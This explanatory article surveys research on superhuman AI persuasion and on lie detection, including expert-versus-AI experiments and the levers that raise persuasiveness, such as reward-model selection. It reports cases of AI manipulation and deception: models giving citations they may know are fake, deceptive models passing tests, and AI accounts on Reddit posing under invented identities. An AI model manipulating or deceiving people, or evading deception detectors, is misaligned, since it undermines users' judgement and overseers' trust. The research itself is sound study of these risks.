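# Superhuman persuasion and lie detection: how an AI could shape human decisions

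## What superhuman persuasion and lie detection mean

Superhuman persuasion is the ability to change what people believe or do more effectively than the best human persuaders could under the same conditions. Lie detection is the ability to tell whether a speaker believes what they are saying. Both matter for artificial intelligence because people ask large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, about politics, money and health, and sometimes act on the answers. An AI that persuades well can change a decision that is formally a person's to make. How well that person can resist depends partly on whether anyone can tell when the AI is lying.

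### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion, the broadest of the terms, means changing what a person believes or does through communication, whether the content is true or false. A salesman persuades a homeowner if he shows her, with figures she can check, that a heat pump would lower her bills. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement instead of informing it. The salesman manipulates her if he learns that she worries about her children's health and keeps bringing it up, though it has no bearing on the pump. Deception means deliberately causing a false belief. The salesman deceives her if he says that the subsidy ends on Friday, knowing that it runs all year.

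In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) treat manipulation as a harmful kind of persuasion, and deception as a special case of manipulation. They contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which succeeds only if the evidence holds up under the listener's own scrutiny. They also distinguish it from coercion, which takes options away by force, and from nudging, which changes the setting in which a person chooses.

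Other definitions put more weight on concealment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influence without the target's full awareness or understanding, and *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) also stresses that it often works covertly. An undisguised appeal to fear might not count as manipulation under a test of awareness, because the listener can see what the speaker is doing, but it might still count under a test of whether it exploits a weakness in judgement.

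Some cases are hard to classify under any definition. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a research review, gives the selective use of facts as an example where there may be no clear line. An advocate who cites five true facts and leaves out a sixth both informs and steers the listener. The review adds that people or AI systems told to change someone's mind will probably mix rational and manipulative methods, which makes it hard to tell afterwards which of them changed the person's mind.

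### Three thresholds

Claims about persuasive AI often fail to distinguish between three very different levels of skill: persuading better than an average person, persuading better than trained experts, and being able to convince anyone of anything. In this context, "superhuman" roughly means the second level.

Persuading people better than the average person does is a low bar, since most people have little practice at changing strangers' minds. It could still matter, because one AI system can hold a great many conversations at once. Beating experts is a stronger claim. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems have done it in written conversation, against opponents who included world-champion debaters. The claim that an AI could convince anyone of anything is of a different kind, and the writers who take persuasive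 AI most seriously mostly decline to make it.

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Persuasion Tools*, asked whether AI that isn't generally intelligent could bring about a takeover just by making propaganda and similar tools more effective. He expected progress to be slow, defences to improve, and society to get somewhat, though not massively, worse at working out what is true. Burtell and Woodside, in *Artificial Influence* (2023), went further and warned that ubiquitous, highly persuasive systems could contribute to humans losing control of their own future. They also dropped the usual requirement that a persuader intends to persuade. Their example was Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who concluded in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, although Google had not meant it to convince him of that.

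The best-known statement of the idea came from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. In a social media post on 25 October 2023, which the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* page reproduces, he predicted that AI would achieve "superhuman persuasion" well before it surpassed people in general intelligence. He added that this could lead to "some very strange outcomes". He gave no date and did not specify how far AI's persuasion would exceed human skill. Lee (2023) reported the remark for Fox News the following week in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*.

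Altman's emphasis had shifted by October 2025. In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (Conversations with Tyler, 2025), an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, he worried about a model that the whole world talks to and that "subtly convinces you of something" without any intention behind it. Cowen replied that, as a professor, he finds people pretty hard to persuade. Both could be right, because a small push in the same direction on hundreds of millions of people might change a society even if each person was hard to persuade, and such a push would not require expert skill.

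*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a fictional forecast in which an AI comes to steer a company and a government. In an appendix, Kokotajlo and colleagues write that they are "intentionally not claiming" that a superintelligent AI could convince any human of anything. The AI in their story is very good at ordinary lobbying and office politics, and it gives better advice than anyone else. They think the plot would hold up even if the AI were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist.

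They do leave the stronger possibility open, and cite in support the AI Box experiment, a role-playing game in which one player plays an AI confined to a computer and tries to persuade the other to let it out. Some of the "AI" players have won and some have lost. Since both players are human, the game is evidence that people overrate their own resolve, but only weak evidence about what a machine could do.

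In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, one of the forecast's co-authors, argues that persuasive skill need not stop at the level of the best humans. Persuasive talent seems to follow a bell curve, with a few people like Bill Clinton at the far end. If charisma had a natural limit near Clinton's level, many talented people would cluster there, just as many runners would tie at 15 miles an hour if nothing could move faster. A lone outlier suggests that the highest level seen so far depends on the size of the population. Alexander only "weakly" predicts that persuasion beyond the human range is possible, and he warns readers against picturing hypnosis. He has in mind a few steps beyond Steve Jobs, on a scale that rises from a popular schoolmate to a very good salesman to Jobs.

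One reply, in a comment on the forum post *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, is that natural selection may already have honed human persuasion, because persuading others has long affected how many children people have. This gives reason to expect humans to be good at persuasion, but less clearly to expect them to be near the limit. The defeat of elite debaters suggests that they were not, at least in writing.

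*powerful misaligned ais may be extremely persuasive*, a 2026 forum post, makes the most modest version of the argument. It supposes that an AI could get most people to accept something "slightly crazy", such as that a politician's longtime adviser is secretly undermining them. The argument doesn't require the AI to convince anyone that 1+1 = 3. A commenter objected that this hardly depends on persuasive skill, because the politician gives way to an AI that has been right so often before, and the problem is deference to a competent AI. The objection seems fair, and it means that short conversations between strangers can test skill at arguing but not the effect of trust built up over months.

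So the serious arguments depend on an AI that persuades about as well as a good professional, or slightly better, and has advantages that human professionals lack, such as speed, reach and a record of useful advice.

### How researchers measure a persuasive effect

Most experiments on persuasion share a basic design. Suppose 1,000 people take part in an experiment about whether a city should close its centre to private cars. Each person first rates their agreement with the proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns 500 of them to talk with an AI instructed to argue for the closure. The other 500, the control group, chat with an AI about something neutral, such as gardening. Afterwards everyone rates the proposal again.

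Say that both groups start at an average of 45. The people who heard the case for closure finish at 54, and the control group finishes at 46. The persuasive effect is the difference between the final averages:

54 − 46 = 8 points

The rise from 45 to 54 would overstate the effect of persuasion, because the control group also went up by a point without hearing any argument. Answers drift when people are asked the same question twice. Assigning people to groups at random makes the comparison fair, because the groups should then differ, on average, only in the conversation they had.

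A different sample of 1,000 people would have produced a slightly different figure, so researchers report a confidence interval. Suppose the final ratings within each group have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 25 points. The standard error of the difference is then √(25²/500 + 25²/500), or about 1.58. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from 4.9 to 11.1 points. If researchers repeated the experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true effect.

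Adjusting for each person's first rating narrows that range. People who start out in favour tend to finish in favour, so much of the spread in the final ratings has nothing to do with the conversation. If the first and final ratings have a correlation of 0.8, the adjustment cuts the spread from 25 points to 15 and narrows the range to between 6.1 and 9.9. Hackenburg and colleagues make this adjustment. Their conversations had a median length of 14 minutes, and their control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

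To compare an AI with human persuaders, researchers add a group that talks to a person. If the humans achieve 5 points in the example, the AI's advantage is 3 points, and researchers need to calculate a separate interval for that difference. With another 500 people and no adjustment, the interval would run from −0.1 to 6.1, so the AI might have no advantage. With the adjustment, it would run from 1.1 to 4.9.

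An effect of 8 points is an average. Everyone may have moved by 8 points, or one person in ten by 80 and the rest not at all. A change in someone's rating also doesn't always change what they do, so Akbulut and colleagues followed their conversations with tasks that asked people to commit themselves, in one case with money. Their control group read information cards slanted towards one option, so their effects show what a conversation with the model adds to one-sided reading. These effects can't be compared directly with those from a study whose control group had a neutral chat, because the baselines differ.

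A change in ratings also does not show how the persuader caused it. Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome "persuasive efficacy" because both honest arguments and manipulative tactics may contribute to it, and they count the manipulative tactics separately.

### Lies, errors and strategic deception

A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, whether or not it is. A witness who remembers a blue car but says it was red is lying, even if the car was actually red. If the witness misremembers a blue car as red and says so, that is an error.

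Hallucination is the usual term for false but plausible-sounding text from a language model. *Artificial Influence* gives a fairly extreme example in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answered a question about protecting the moon's environment by writing that the moon is home to many unique plants and animals. People generally treat hallucinations as errors. But the word describes only the output, and Kokotajlo and colleagues cite research suggesting that models sometimes have internal information that the citations they give are fake. If so, those citations would be lies, assuming that a language model has beliefs in the sense that lying requires, which is disputed.

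Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone in order to bring about some outcome. It overlaps with lying, but each can occur without the other. Someone who says something absurd as a joke, expecting nobody to believe it, is not trying to cause a false belief. An estate agent who says only true things about a house, but chooses them so that the buyer will assume a faulty roof is sound, deceives without lying.

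Smith and colleagues use animals to show that much misleading behaviour is not strategic. A stick insect fools predators simply by its shape. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, and then plays in the garden, may only have learned that whining opens doors. If it keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, it is probably acting from habit. A poker player, by contrast, bluffs to influence what an opponent believes, and would play differently against someone else. Smith and colleagues most want a detector to catch this strategic kind of deception. Developers can measure a habit such as flattery and reduce it through training, but an AI that reasons about what its overseers believe could adapt to their tests.

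### Lie detection in both directions

An AI that could read people would gain influence over them. In a negotiation, it would know which threats were bluffs. In ordinary conversation, it might tell polite agreement from real agreement and so learn which arguments had worked. Lie detection could also have benefits. Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine governments verifying a treaty by questioning each other's officials under an AI lie detector. They also say that today's lie detectors don't work very well and that politicians would have their own reasons to resist better ones. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander describes a way around even a perfect detector. Subordinates could lie to the President about the real plan, then send the President to take the test. The President would pass by sincerely repeating the lie, since a lie detector can reveal only what a speaker believes.

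People who could tell when an AI is lying would have a check on its influence. Smith and colleagues suggest running a detector that raises an alarm when a model is being deceptive, both during safety tests and after release. Watching the model's behavior may not be enough, since a sufficiently capable deceptive model could behave just like an honest one. A detector could also help people faced with a persuasive argument from an AI, since they rarely have time to check every claim. But it would miss the model's honest mistakes and misleading arguments built entirely from true facts.

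Alexander expects that reliable lie detectors for AIs would make it much easier to ensure that AIs do what people want, but asks whether people should believe the AIs that invented and tested the detector when they say it works.

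## How AI compares with expert human persuaders

Until 2026, most experiments suggested that AI systems persuaded about as well as people did. Those experiments used weaker models than today's, and often compared them with people who had no special skill at persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues compared leading AI models with people who had a record of persuading others, including world-championship debaters and professional fundraisers. The AI models were more persuasive than every group.

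### Earlier comparisons

Two earlier papers that Hackenburg and colleagues cite show how recent the change is. *An Autonomous Debating System* (Slonim and colleagues, 2021) described an IBM system that could hold a full live debate with a person, including an opening speech and rebuttals, but expert human debaters were still better. Two years later, a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang pooled the results of many experiments and found that AI and people were about equally persuasive overall. Most of the systems it covered were much simpler than today's chatbots.

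In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people hold short debates against either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent was given basic facts about the participant's background. When GPT-4 had those facts, it was more persuasive than a human opponent 64.4% of the time, excluding cases where the two were equally persuasive. Those odds are about 1.8 to 1, or 81.2% higher than even odds. The confidence interval for the increase ran from 26.0% to 160.7%, so GPT-4 very probably had an advantage, but it could have been modest or very large.

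The contest was closer against skilled opponents. In *This House Debates AI*, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took part in 100 debates against 20 experienced human debaters. Five people judged each debate without knowing who had taken part. The model won 51.2% of the time and came sixth out of 21 on average score. However, the judges rated the quality of the debating, and a debater can win on that measure without changing anyone's mind.

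Another meta-analysis, from 2025, pooled seven studies of language models and again found no significant difference between AI and people. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, cites it alongside a 2024 test by Anthropic, which found its Claude 3 model about as persuasive as human writers. But Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, points out that results varied widely between the seven studies. Most of the variation was explained by the model, the topic, and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message. The average is therefore a poor guide to how persuasive a newer model can be in a live conversation, and the experiments of 2026 have superseded it.

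### How the four experiments worked

Hackenburg and colleagues ran their four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. In total, 6,923 people took part as listeners and had 18,978 conversations. The researchers preregistered all four experiments, which means they recorded their methods and planned analyses before collecting data. This makes it harder to try many analyses and report only the most striking results.

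The first three experiments followed the usual design, in which listeners gave a rating before and after a typed conversation. They used ten statements about British policy, including keeping the monarchy, legalising assisted suicide and backing a peace deal in which Ukraine gives up territory. Each statement included a drawback, so listeners saw at least one objection before the conversation began. For instance, the statement in favour of raising the state pension age added that more people in demanding jobs would have to work into their late 60s.

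The human persuaders and the AI models were online at the same time, so a program could randomly assign each arriving listener to a human, an AI model or the control group. The researchers did not tell listeners whether their partner was a person or a machine. The partners alternated writing for up to ten turns, and the listener could end the conversation after the second. A typical conversation about policy lasted seven turns.

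Many listeners took part more than once, and each human persuader talked to several of them, so the conversations weren't independent of one another. The researchers allowed for this with a statistical model of roughly this form:

final rating = constant + b × first rating + issue + group + c × number of earlier conversations + persuader + listener + error

The "group" term gives the persuasive effect of each kind of persuader, after accounting for the other terms in the equation. The "issue" term accounts for people changing their minds more readily about some subjects than others. The "persuader" and "listener" terms account for individuals who are unusually persuasive or unusually easy to persuade. Without the persuader term, a few very good or very bad debaters with many conversations each could make the average for all debaters look more certain than it was.

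The AI models included Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20. The two Claude models were the strongest persuaders, according to Clark in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 462*.

### AI's lead over each group

The least selective group was random laypeople from Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid research. A second group was laypeople who had won a four-round online persuasion tournament that the researchers set up to find talented persuaders. They competed for a pool of cash prizes. The elite debaters had competed at world championships.

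Nineteen professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm took part in the third experiment. The typical canvasser had already had about 10,000 conversations for various causes. They earned £140 an hour, could win the same prizes as the tournament winners, and received the issues a week in advance.

Hackenburg and colleagues tried to give their experts every chance. Over the course of the experiments, experts chose their own issues, did research beforehand, practised live for hours and competed for bonuses of £1,000. AI still did better than all of the groups:

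| Human group | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |

The 95% confidence interval for the lead over the canvassers ran from 4.3 to 7.5 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

The canvassers moved their listeners by 6.9 points compared with the control group. AI's effect in the first two experiments averaged 13.9 points, which suggests an effect of about 9 points for elite debaters and a little under 6 for random laypeople. By these estimates, AI was more than twice as persuasive as an ordinary person and about one and a half times as persuasive as an elite debater.

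The canvassers did no better than laypeople who had won an online tournament, which is a little surprising. One possible reason is that canvassers mostly persuade people by speaking to them. After ten thousand conversations, a canvasser may have learned to read faces and judge when to stop talking, but those skills are not much use in a text chat. The tournament winners had already shown they could persuade people online.

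AI led on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points, and in 45 of the 49 subgroups of listeners that the researchers examined. Its lead was larger among people who agreed less with the statement at the start. It was 8.7 points for a listener a quarter of the way up the range of first ratings, and 3.7 for one three-quarters of the way up. Some of that difference may arise because a person who starts at 90 can rise by only 10 points, whoever they talk to. Knowledge of the issue seems to have offered a little protection, since the lead was 5.4 points among people who already knew more about it and 7.0 among those who knew less.

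### Why coaching barely helped

After the first experiment, 43 of the elite debaters came back for a second, this time with a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them. As Clark describes it, they could chat with the AI, see how the researchers had prompted it, and reread their own earlier conversations, each marked with how far it had shifted the listener's rating. They could also pick any moment in an old conversation and see what the AI would have written in their place.

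Few professional persuaders get feedback this good. A canvasser finds out whether someone gave money, but not how close those who refused came to giving, or what a stronger persuader would have said at the same moment. Even so, AI's lead over the coached debaters was only half a point smaller than its lead over elite debaters in the first experiment. If these leads are about as uncertain as the lead over the canvassers, a change of half a point could easily be chance. The debaters who chose to return may also have been the keenest, in which case even that small gain might not be due to coaching.

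The most likely explanation is that the tool could show debaters what to write but could not help them type it any faster. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and message lengths, the coached debaters were as persuasive as it was.

### Whether any individual beat the AI

Group averages could hide a few exceptional people, so the researchers also estimated how persuasive each human was. The best, a coached elite debater, was still 4.0 points below the AI.

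That figure comes from a method that pulls each person's estimate towards the average for their group. This reduces the risk that someone with only a few dozen conversations will look brilliant because of a lucky draw of listeners, but it could also hide someone who really is exceptionally persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without the adjustment. Of 318 individual estimates, three were above the AI's by a margin that would look statistically significant if considered alone. If all of the humans had been exactly as persuasive as the AI, chance alone would have produced about 16 such results, so these three are not evidence that the adjustment hid exceptional persuaders.

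They also estimated that a new person drawn from any of these groups would have less than a 0.1% chance of beating the AI. This estimate assumes that persuasive skill follows a bell curve within each group. The curves were narrow, with a typical standard deviation of 0.7 points, so the average elite debater was more than six standard deviations below the AI.

Hardly anyone stood out in these conversations, which bears on Scott Alexander's argument from rare talents like Bill Clinton. Even someone with Clinton's talent might have lost to the AI. Or 15 minutes of typing may give unusual talent very little room to show, so that everyone with a reasonable command of the arguments scores about the same. The data fit both explanations, and only a test with more time, or with speech, could distinguish between them.

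### Real money for charity

In the fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people for money, for two reasons. Listeners can change their rating on a scale without giving anything up, and earlier research had found that AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour could be unrelated. That research had also found that conversations packed with information were worse at getting people to take political action.

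They worked with AppcoUK, a fundraising firm whose canvassing team had collected donations for the charity Save the Children from 2016 to 2023. Eighteen of its canvassers took part, again for £140 an hour plus prizes. Each listener talked to a canvasser, to Claude Opus 4.6 or, in the control group, to an AI about an unrelated topic. Listeners then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. The persuasive conversations typically lasted ten minutes.

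The researchers restricted the AI to a single preregistered strategy, which was to give concrete facts about what an individual donation achieves. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation from a £1 bonus by 6.6 pence, while the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, nearly 15 pence more than the canvassers.

These numbers come from the latest version of the paper, dated November 2026. The June version gave a lead of 10.8 pence, and press coverage at the time, including Clark's, described the AI as "nearly 3x more effective" than the canvassers. In the revised figures, the ratio is slightly more than three. The ratio is less reliable than the gap in pence because the canvassers' own effect was uncertain. In the June version, the confidence interval for that effect ran from 0.0 to 12.8 pence, and dividing by a number that might be close to zero can produce almost any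 ratio. The interval for the AI's lead ran from 6.4 to 15.1 pence, well above zero.

The June analysis also showed that the extra money came from both more donors and larger donations. The share of people who gave any of their bonus was 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and those who gave donated 12.9 pence more on average.

Afterwards, listeners answered questions about seven ways a conversation might lead someone to give, such as stirring emotions, supplying facts about the charity's impact and helping the person form a definite plan to donate. The AI scored higher than the canvassers on all seven, although its instructions covered only one. It may have used the other methods without instruction. But donating might also make people remember the whole conversation more warmly, and listeners did rate the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to.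 Because the AI scored higher on every method, the ratings can't show which one worked.

The main weakness of this experiment is its small stakes. Between 2016 and 2023 AppcoUK's team raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors, or about £36.50 each. The people in the experiment were deciding about at most £1, which they had only just received. Linch argues that the paper overstates its result, since decisions about fractions of a pound may be a poor guide to ordinary donations. That seems right about the size of the effect, but it is less clear why small stakes would favour the AI over the canvassers, who were asking for the same small amounts. A canvasser's particular skill may, however, lie in overcoming people's reluctance to give larger sums.

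### What was left after several months

In September 2026, the researchers followed up with their listeners, five to ten months after the original conversations. Earlier follow-ups of AI persuasion had stopped at one or two months. AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 15% of its original size. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on donations.

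Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was still ahead of the human persuaders and had kept at least as large a share of its original effect as they had. But people may also change minds durably. The humans started with a smaller effect, and if it had faded at the same rate as AI's, an initial 7 to 9 points would have shrunk to little more than 1 point, which is very hard to distinguish from zero.

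AI's persuasive effect did not fade faster than the humans'. The researchers had some reason to expect that it would, because AI's long, quick messages may have left listeners less chance to think of objections, and opinions that people adopt without much thought tend to fade sooner.

The follow-up also helps with an old worry about such experiments, that people may change their rating to please the researchers or click carelessly. Neither would be likely to produce a change that was still measurable half a year later. But the remaining 1.9 points show only that at least some of the original 12.9-point change was real.

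The fading of the effect matters as much as the AI's lead to anyone who hopes to use such a system or worries about others using it. After fading, the shift from a single conversation is about 2 points on a 100-point scale. These experiments did not test whether further conversations would add to that shift or only restore what had faded.

### How far "superhuman" is earned

Hackenburg and colleagues say that their AI beat "the most prepared, incentivized, and expert humans we could recruit", but that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better. Champion debaters are in some ways an odd stand-in for these people, because they train to impress judges who are supposed to put their own opinions aside, whereas the experiments scored persuaders by the listener's own opinion. The canvassers, who do persuade ordinary people for a living, did worse than the debaters, but none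 of them was a leading politician.

The AI and the human persuaders had the same listeners, issues and time limits, but the AI could write far more. Its lead could therefore come from speed rather than greater skill at persuasion. This distinction matters little in practice, since nobody who deploys a persuasive AI has a reason to slow it down, but it matters more for forecasts. A lead that comes from producing more material doesn't show that these models understand people better than a good canvasser does, and it might shrink where speed is less useful.

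Speech is one such setting, since nobody can take in a spoken argument as fast as they can read one. Face to face, people can also use warmth and timing in ways that text doesn't allow. Some evidence suggests that this wouldn't close the gap with AI. Hackenburg and colleagues cite one study in which political videos were only slightly more persuasive than text, and another in which attentive, non-judgemental listening over video did not increase persuasion. Neither study compared a person with an AI, so AI's lead has been shown only in typed conversation.

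The persuaders and listeners were also strangers, so the persuaders couldn't draw on the trust that a friend or doctor has. It isn't clear which side this favored, because a person who consults the same AI every day may come to trust it too. The listeners had volunteered to sit through the conversation for pay, and many came back for several sessions. AI was already ahead in their first session, so experience as participants doesn't explain its lead. But people who would never sign up for such a conversation might react differently.

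Listeners did not know who they were talking to, which may have reduced the AI's lead instead of creating it. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that their partner was a chatbot and others that it was a person. People who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Tomaino found that many people think of an AI's position as fixed, and so see no point in trying to change it. Few people have strong feelings about when to exercise, though, and the result might not hold for immigration or assisted suicide.

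Linch rates AI's persuasive ability much lower. He sets out four levels: the median human, the median professional at work, the best humans (Henry Kissinger at diplomacy, for example) and the superhuman. He places current AI between the first two. He accepts that AI wins in the laboratory, but gives more weight to how little AI persuasion he sees in the world. Tadepalli describes the same gap between laboratory results and the real world, and calls AI superhuman "on paper".

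Much of this disagreement is about what counts as persuasion. Linch includes mass persuasion, building relationships, capturing attention and inventing new ideologies, and an experiment built on 14-minute chats provides little evidence about any of those. A lack of visible effects is also weak evidence about skill, because a very persuasive AI may have few chances to talk to people. The evidence supports calling AI superhuman at one-to-one typed argument with strangers, compared with everyone the researchers have tested, but not at persuasion in Linch's broad sense.

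One test has come closer to ordinary life, and it caused a scandal. Researchers in Zurich secretly used AI accounts running on GPT-4o to post on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. According to Linch, the accounts were better at changing minds than about 98% of the forum's users. In an earlier OpenAI test, contractors had rated the same model's arguments at only about the 78th percentile. Linch takes the difference as a sign that laboratory tests understate what the models can do.

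However, one of the two figures is a rating of written arguments, while the other is a count of people who changed their minds. The Zurich accounts also invented identities, including a trauma counsellor and a rape victim, so some of their success may have come from the false biographies rather than the arguments. Human users could have lied in the same way, though presumably most of them didn't. The researchers abandoned the study after a public backlash.

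## What makes an AI's arguments persuasive

The AI models that beat the debaters had fairly plain instructions to give listeners facts and evidence. The researchers chose that approach because of an earlier and much larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in 2025. In it, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues investigated which features of an AI make it persuasive. They had 19 language models argue for positions on 707 British political issues. The three experiments had 76,977 participants, or about 42,000 different people, since many took part more than once.

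The researchers randomly varied the model, its instructions, its training and the information it had about the listener. A program built on GPT-4o picked out the models' fact-checkable claims, 466,769 in all, and a version of GPT-4o with web search rated the accuracy of each from 0 to 100. On a sample of messages, these ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

### Model size

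Developers usually make a language model more capable by training a larger network on more text. A common measure of scale is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that the training took. Across the 17 models without any special training in persuasion, the persuasive effect rose by 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in compute:

gain in points = 1.59 × log₁₀(new compute ÷ old compute)

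A model with 100 times the compute of the largest in the study would therefore add only about 3.2 points to an effect of 10.6 points.

The clearest evidence for this relationship comes from open models, which Hackenburg and colleagues could train for conversation in the same way. Their gain in persuasiveness was 1.83 points for each tenfold increase in scale. Among commercial models, which companies had trained by their own undisclosed methods, the gain was 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85, so scale may have had no effect.

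Two versions of GPT-4o show how much those methods can matter. The version from March 2025 was 3.5 points more persuasive than the one from August 2024, though the two are thought to be the same size. The March version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which are probably much larger. OpenAI's changes between the two versions increased persuasiveness by more than a hundredfold increase in compute would be expected to.

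### Personalisation

Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring an AI's arguments to each listener, which many people worry about, made them only slightly more persuasive. They tested three methods. In the first, they gave the model the listener's first rating and written reasons for it. In the second, they trained models on conversations that included details such as age, gender and party. In the third, they gave the same details to a system that chose between possible replies. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and no method added more than 1 point.

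Tailoring helps only if different people respond to different arguments, so this result may mean that people respond to political arguments in much the same way. It could instead mean that the AI learns what it needs during the conversation. Someone who objects to a tax because of its effect on small shops will probably say so, and then the model can answer the objection without knowing anything about them in advance.

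Some researchers still rate personalisation much more highly. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes it as a decisive factor, based on GPT-4's success in short debates when it had facts about its opponents. But that result compares an AI that had personal facts with humans who did not, so it doesn't separate the effect of the facts from any advantage GPT-4 had without them.

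In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised fundraising appeals raised more money than generic ones in one of two studies. Appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both, so an AI that judges its listener badly may do better with a generic appeal.

The disagreement may also arise because "personalization" refers to several techniques. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) distinguishes between signalling that a message is meant for the reader, telling readers something about themselves, and choosing content to suit their situation. These could easily have different effects. The 2025 estimate is the most precise for political argument, but it covers only personalization based on a few facts about a stranger.

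### Instructions

In each conversation, the model received one of eight prompts. The simplest was only an instruction to be as persuasive as it could. The others each described a strategy, such as telling stories or appealing to what similar people think.

The prompt that asked for facts and evidence worked best. It produced an effect of 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points from the simplest prompt. The next-best strategy was only 1.4 points better than the simplest prompt.

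Two techniques with a good reputation among campaigners, moral reframing and deep canvassing, did worse than no strategy. Moral reframing presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values. In deep canvassing, the persuader draws out the listener's views at length before arguing. Human canvassers have made lasting changes to people's views with deep canvassing, so it may have done poorly here because AI models were using it. People may not care much about being listened to by a machine, or these models may have been bad at the technique.

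### How a reward model picks the next reply

Post-training is the training a model receives after it has learned from general text. Hackenburg and colleagues tested two kinds aimed at persuasion. In the first, imitation, they trained models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment. This added 0.26 points, which could be due to chance. The gain may have been small because many of those conversations succeeded with listeners who were easy to persuade, so a model would learn little from copying them.

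The second kind used a reward model, a separate model that scores possible replies. It works as follows:

1. The researchers take 56,283 past conversations in which they know how far the listener's opinion moved.
2. They train a copy of GPT-4o to read a conversation up to any point and predict how far the listener will move by the end. This copy is the reward model.
3. In a new conversation, the persuading model writes at least 12 different replies to the listener's latest message. In the last experiment it wrote 20.
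4. The reward model scores every reply, and the program sends only the one with the highest score. When the listener answers, steps 3 and 4 start again.

The persuading model stays the same, but it makes several attempts at every turn, and the listener sees only the one chosen as best.

A little statistics shows what limits this method. Suppose that the replies differ in how persuasive they really are, with a standard deviation of σ points, and that the reward model's scores have a correlation of ρ with their real persuasiveness. If both follow bell curves, choosing the top-scoring reply of 12 improves on a random reply by, on average:

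gain per reply ≈ 1.63 × ρ × σ

With 20 replies, the 1.63 rises only to 1.87. Writing more replies therefore helps much less than having varied replies and a reward model that separates good ones from bad.

On the open Llama models, the reward model added 2.32 points to an effect of 7.3. On commercial models it added only 0.63 points to an effect of 9.8, perhaps because their replies to a given message are more alike. With the reward model, a Llama model small enough to run on a laptop became at least as persuasive as GPT-4o was in August 2024. Post-training increased persuasiveness by up to 51%.

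| Change | Gain, in points | Effect before the change |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the training compute | 1.59 | 10.6 |
| Personalisation | 0.43 | 8.5 |
| Prompt asking for facts and evidence | 2.29 | 8.3 |
| Reward model, open Llama models | 2.32 | 7.3 |
| Reward model, commercial models | 0.63 | 9.8 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.50 | 8.6 |

All of these gains are in how much people agree. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) examines the separate question of whether AI can get people to act.

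### The cost in accuracy

Most of what the models said was accurate. The automated checker gave 81% of claims a score above 50 out of 100. But the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate:

- When GPT-4o (March 2025) had the prompt asking for facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. GPT-4.5 fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.
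- The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made 12.5 percentage points fewer accurate claims than the August 2024 version.
- The reward model lowered the accuracy of the Llama models by 2.2 percentage points. Imitation, which had not made them more persuasive, raised it by 4.9.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that an AI combining the most persuasive settings would have an effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. Among people who disagreed at the start, the effect would be 26.1 points. Such an AI would make 22.5 claims per conversation, of which nearly seven (30%) would be inaccurate. The average condition had 5.6 claims per conversation, of which about one (16%) was inaccurate.

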